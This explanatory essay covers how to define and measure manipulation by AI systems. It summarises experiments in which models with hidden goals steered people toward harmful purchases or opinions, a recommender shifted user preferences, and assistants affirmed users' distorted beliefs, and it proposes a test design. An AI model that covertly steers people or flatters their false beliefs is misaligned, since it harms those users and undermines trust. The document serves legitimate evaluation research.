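Loss of options is hard to compute because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With five possible moves, there are 125 sequences of three steps and nearly ten million of ten, and each needs many simulated runs if the outcome is uncertain. A short horizon keeps the calculation manageable but can change the answer. If walking round a parked robot takes five steps, a three-step calculation shows a lost option that a six-step calculation would not.

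Yang and colleagues used three steps and simplified further. Their program varies only the person's first move, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random, and records where the person ends up. The assistant's training therefore affects the score only through the positions it has already brought about. From the same position, an assistant that always steps aside and one that always steps in the way would get the same score, although the formal definition would give them different scores. Their definition also uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. In the original two-pot kitchen, the coin-tossing robot that keeps driving the person away from their preferred pot would therefore seem to empower them, because it raises the information their actions give about where they will stand from 0.469 bits to 1 bit.

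There is no simulator for people in a real kitchen, so an experimenter can pick a few outcomes that people care about and ask them to attempt each one, both with the partner and with the reference. Attempting four outcomes 20 times with each of the two partners takes 160 rounds, which is manageable.

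## Telling manipulation from other influence

Counting the options a person loses can't detect a partner that leaves every option open but changes which one the person wants. Suppose a cook spends 30% of their steps serving soup when a kitchen robot leaves the clean plates in the cupboard, and 70% when the robot puts them next to the cook. Moving the plates has an influence of 40 percentage points, but whether it is also manipulation depends on other facts.

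In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) group those facts under four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on manipulation that no designer planned. They don't settle on one definition, because philosophers disagree about which of the four are necessary even for manipulation between people.

### What each criterion needs

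An AI system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Identifying an incentive therefore requires knowing how the system was trained, as well as how it behaves. One method is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to everything they affect, including the reward. There is an incentive if a path from actions to reward runs through the person's behaviour or preferences. For example, a robot that earns points for every soup served has such a path if where it puts a plate affects what the cook does, and so how many soups are served. A robot that puts plates on the counter because the cupboard is full has no such path, though it might influence the cook just as much. The training data also matters, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

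A system may never act on an incentive, for example because its training was too short, so Carroll and colleagues treat *intent* separately. They say a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. One test they discuss is whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the kitchen, an experimenter could let the robot keep learning with a cook who ignores the plates. If the robot stops putting them out, or finds another way to get the cook serving, it was putting them out for their effect on the cook. The original 40 points can't show this because they measure only how the cook responded to the robot.

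*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask them, but people can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking whether the robot tried to make them serve invites the answer yes. They may also be unaware of different things, including the system's aim, its training and the fact that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. A cook's behaviour could shift by 40 points in either case, so the size of the shift doesn't distinguish persuasion from coercion.

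They cite a counterfactual definition of *harm*, under which an action harms someone who would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply it, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise and a standard for "better off". For example, the plates help a cook who wants to finish early but hurt one who came to practise chopping. Large effects can also be the purpose of a system, such as a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises.

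On some accounts, manipulation can be harmful even if it has no effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

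### Whether manipulation requires intent

The argument for requiring intent is that a definition without it includes accidents. A robot that is still learning tries actions at random, and might once hide the tomatoes where the cook won't look. This is covert, harms a cook who wanted tomato soup, and may earn the robot a reward, but it seems odd to call it manipulation if the robot never does it again. Some philosophical definitions require intent, including one that describes manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making.

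A rule that depends on intent would be hard to apply to AI systems, because nobody agrees on how to measure intent in them or how much of it would be enough. The philosopher Baron argues that even a human can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. In financial law, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

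A simpler way to rule out accidents is to require that the behaviour recurs. A robot that hides the tomatoes in session after session isn't doing so by accident, whatever is going on inside it, and recurrence is easy to measure. Intent matters more when designers want to fix the behaviour, because a robot that adapts to keep its influence may just find another method if they stop it from hiding tomatoes.

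### Preferences compared with a reference policy

Harm is especially hard to judge when influence changes what people want, because they may be perfectly satisfied afterwards. The 2022 study of recommender systems by Carroll and colleagues deals with this by predicting how preferences would have moved under a reference policy and penalising the excess:

1. Train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. It infers each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice, with an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
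2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender and with the reference, which picks items at random.
3. Score what users choose with the new recommender twice, once by the preferences they now have and once by those they would have had under the reference.

The excess shift is the difference between the two scores, added up over time:

D = Σ E[ r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, vₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the new recommender, vₜ their preferences under the reference, and r the value of the item to someone with those preferences. For example, if a cook rates onion soup 8 out of 10 after a month with a robot but would have rated it 3 after a month with the reference, each onion soup the cook chooses adds 5 to D.

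In training, the penalised recommender earned the sum of three scores: the value of its items by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences and by their preferences under the reference. These are averages over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By reference preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
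| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender scored best on the preferences it had helped to create and worst on the other two standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight. Since the penalised recommender was trained on these three scores, the result shows that the training worked, but not that the scores capture what users would want. The researchers also designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded.

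The table assumes perfect knowledge of how preferences change. In practice a designer would have only the learned model, which made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was. For one trained inside that model, the estimated score by reference preferences was 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. The penalised recommender still had the higher estimated score. An auditor using these estimates would therefore have picked the better system when comparing the two, but might have approved the worse one when reviewing it alone.

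Using this method in a joint task would require changing the rule that links preferences to choices, as well as collecting new data. A recommender's user picks from a visible list, so each choice is fairly good evidence of preference. But a cook who never uses the left pot may dislike it, or may keep finding the robot there. The rule would have to account for which options the partner leaves open, or lost options would look like changed preferences. The data would have to include people working with several different partner policies, and some rounds after the partner has gone, to show which changes last.

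Choosing the reference is even harder. A random partner gets in the person's way, and an idle one leaves them with all the work, which could also change their preferences. Any reference also involves a judgement about which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask what should happen if users would have become more polarised without the recommender. A cook who comes to love tomato soup because the robot showed them a good recipe would count towards D just like one whom the robot wore down.

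### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments with people can measure a change of opinion directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest wrote with the language model GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions towards the view that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491). Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views.

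Writers who used an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side, whichever side that was. The effect was about half a standard deviation on the posts and smaller on the survey, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant. The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so the control group's lack of an assistant can't explain the results.

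The effect on the posts was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, so some of it came from the convenience of accepting suggestions. The survey offered no suggestions, so its results are better evidence that people's opinions had changed, at least during the session.

Few writers noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's, and 30% of those whose views it opposed, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". But 34% of the first group said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with only about 20% of the second. Noticing a bias is therefore different from noticing its effect on oneself, and a measure of covertness needs to include both. These figures are rough, because a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and because Jakesch and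 colleagues asked about people's original views only at the end, when the assistant had already shifted the answers a little.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in a journal in March 2026, describes the results. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and moved more than when people read similar suggestions as static text. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most people recognised neither the bias nor the change in their own attitudes, and warnings about possible bias made no meaningful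 difference. Telling people about a system's bias is evidently not enough to make its influence open, in the sense that they can recognise and resist it.

### Agents with hidden objectives

In the writing experiments, nobody was clearly worse off for changing their mind. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used a task that included harmful options. They gave 233 people three scenarios each, about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario described an imaginary user and offered four options, one good and three harmful. People rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

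All the agents ran on the model GPT-4o. A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden target and a points system: 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and also a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. These are the shares of decisions that shifted to a harmful option or to the good one:

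| Agent | Purchases: harmful | Purchases: good | Emotional: harmful | Emotional: good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden target and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on harmful purchases, but the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report fits the ones in the table.)

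Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, but the gaps between the neutral agent and the agent with a hidden target are about three times their standard errors, even if each person's three decisions count as only one observation. It is less clear how much of each gap is harm done by the agent with a hidden target. The neutral agent was helpful, so the gap also includes people who would have chosen badly alone but whom the neutral agent would have corrected. Comparison with a group that had no agent would separate that lost help from the harm. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the goals belonged to the imaginary user.

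Giving the agent a list of strategies did not detectably increase the rate of harmful shifts. For purchases, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had the list, compared with 13.2% when it did not. The list may have made people more suspicious about purchases, but the sample was so small that the difference could be chance. For emotional problems, the figures were 9.7% and 8.1%. Nobody was asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious than these figures show. Most people still rated the manipulative agents as helpful.

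### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues measured methods and results separately, in nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People rated their position from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided arguments on flip cards or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of shifting their position in a set direction. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. The other had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards people rated their position again and decided whether to take an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

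Akbulut and colleagues measured *propensity*, how often the model used manipulative methods, by having a second language model check its replies for eight cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. They did this only for the conversations about public policy, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't. They measured *efficacy* by comparing how often people who talked with the model and people who read the flip cards strengthened their belief, switched sides or acted.

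More frequent use of cues did not reliably go with greater influence. In public policy, both versions of the model beat the flip cards on three of four outcomes and did not differ significantly from each other, although one used cues more than three times as often. For investments, the version instructed to manipulate strengthened beliefs more than the other did, but was no better at getting people to switch sides or stake their bonus. In health, it got more people to switch sides than either the other version or the cards.

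This doesn't show that manipulative methods are useless, because efficacy here includes any change of mind. The version without the instructions may have relied on good arguments and the other on pressure, with similar results. In that case, of the two measures, only a count of cues would distinguish the versions.

The results for single cues are harder to interpret. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. But a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns which cues the model may use.

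Efficacy was measured against flip cards that were also one-sided, so it captures what conversation adds to a biased selection of arguments but not the influence of the selection. In the health experiments, the cards were presented as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive. They strengthened more beliefs than the model did when it had no instructions to manipulate.

### What transcripts can show

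Experiments like these last minutes and use tasks that researchers wrote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This sense of disempowerment is unrelated to empowerment measured in bits, since someone with every option open can still be disempowered.

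Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe examples include an assistant confirming a delusion, or a user leaving moral judgements or personal decisions entirely to the assistant. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. They also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none.

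Sharma and colleagues regard the last figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The figures for potential could be wrong in either direction. They come from Claude models, whose ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time on a four-level scale. That is a lenient standard, since a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except severe cases. Because the flagged conversations are so rare, even a low error rate matters. If the models wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

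Even a perfect classifier could not show what users would have believed without the assistant. The assistant most commonly risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with users, who often sought that agreement and built on it. A person who arrives convinced that their colleagues are spying on them might have become just as convinced without the assistant.

### A combined test for a joint task

A joint task allows a better test for manipulation than a transcript does, because an experimenter can assign partners at random and ask people beforehand what they want. Suppose an experimenter suspects that an AI partner trained only on team reward is steering people from tomato soup to onion soup. Before playing, each person privately ranks their goals, such as getting a high score, making the soup they like or having an easy time. The experimenter then randomly pairs each person with either the partner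 under test or a reference partner that does its share of the work in a fixed place.

The first step is to calculate the effect size. If people start an onion soup in 70% of rounds with the tested partner and 40% with the reference, the effect is 30 percentage points. The margin of error is based on the number of people, not the number of rounds.

To measure awareness, the experimenter asks an open question about what the partner was doing, then asks everyone which soup it was pushing them towards, if any. The reference group's answers show how often people say "onion" without having noticed anything. If 50% of the tested group and 20% of the reference group say "onion", the estimated share who noticed is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 38%. The experimenter should separately ask participants whether the partner changed their behaviour, since the writing experiments showed that people can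 notice a push without noticing that it worked.

To test endorsement, the experimenter explains to people what the partner did, asks whether they are happy to have played that way, and asks again a week later. Approval in the moment and continued use are both poor evidence of endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which participants sought AI companionship more even as they enjoyed it less.

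Later approval has a weakness too, since the influence may have produced it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest also asking people in advance how they would want a system to affect them. Another check is to ask the reference group whether they would accept the change. If 80% of the steered group approve of it but only 35% of the reference group would accept it, the steering may have produced the approval, or the steered group may have tried the onion soup and liked it. Asking people for their reasons would help distinguish these explanations.

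The last measurement is how well the session went by the goals that each person ranked at the start. Team score can't replace this, because it may rise while people who wanted to make tomato soup hardly get to. The same effect of 30 points can then have quite different interpretations:

| Did people notice? | Do they endorse it later? | Result by their own goals | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
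| Mostly | Yes | Better | Help or persuasion |
| Rarely | Yes | Better | Covert guidance, which is manipulation only if the definition doesn't require harm |
| Rarely | No | Worse | Manipulation, unless the definition requires intent |
| Mostly | No | Worse | Pressure, and possibly coercion if the partner removed options |

Real results will often fall between these rows, and averages can hide the people who matter most. If 80% endorse the change, the other 20% may be exactly those who wanted tomato soup, so the analyst should also look at each person's four measurements together. An average effect near zero does not rule out influence by the partner, which may have pushed half the people towards onions and the other half away from them.
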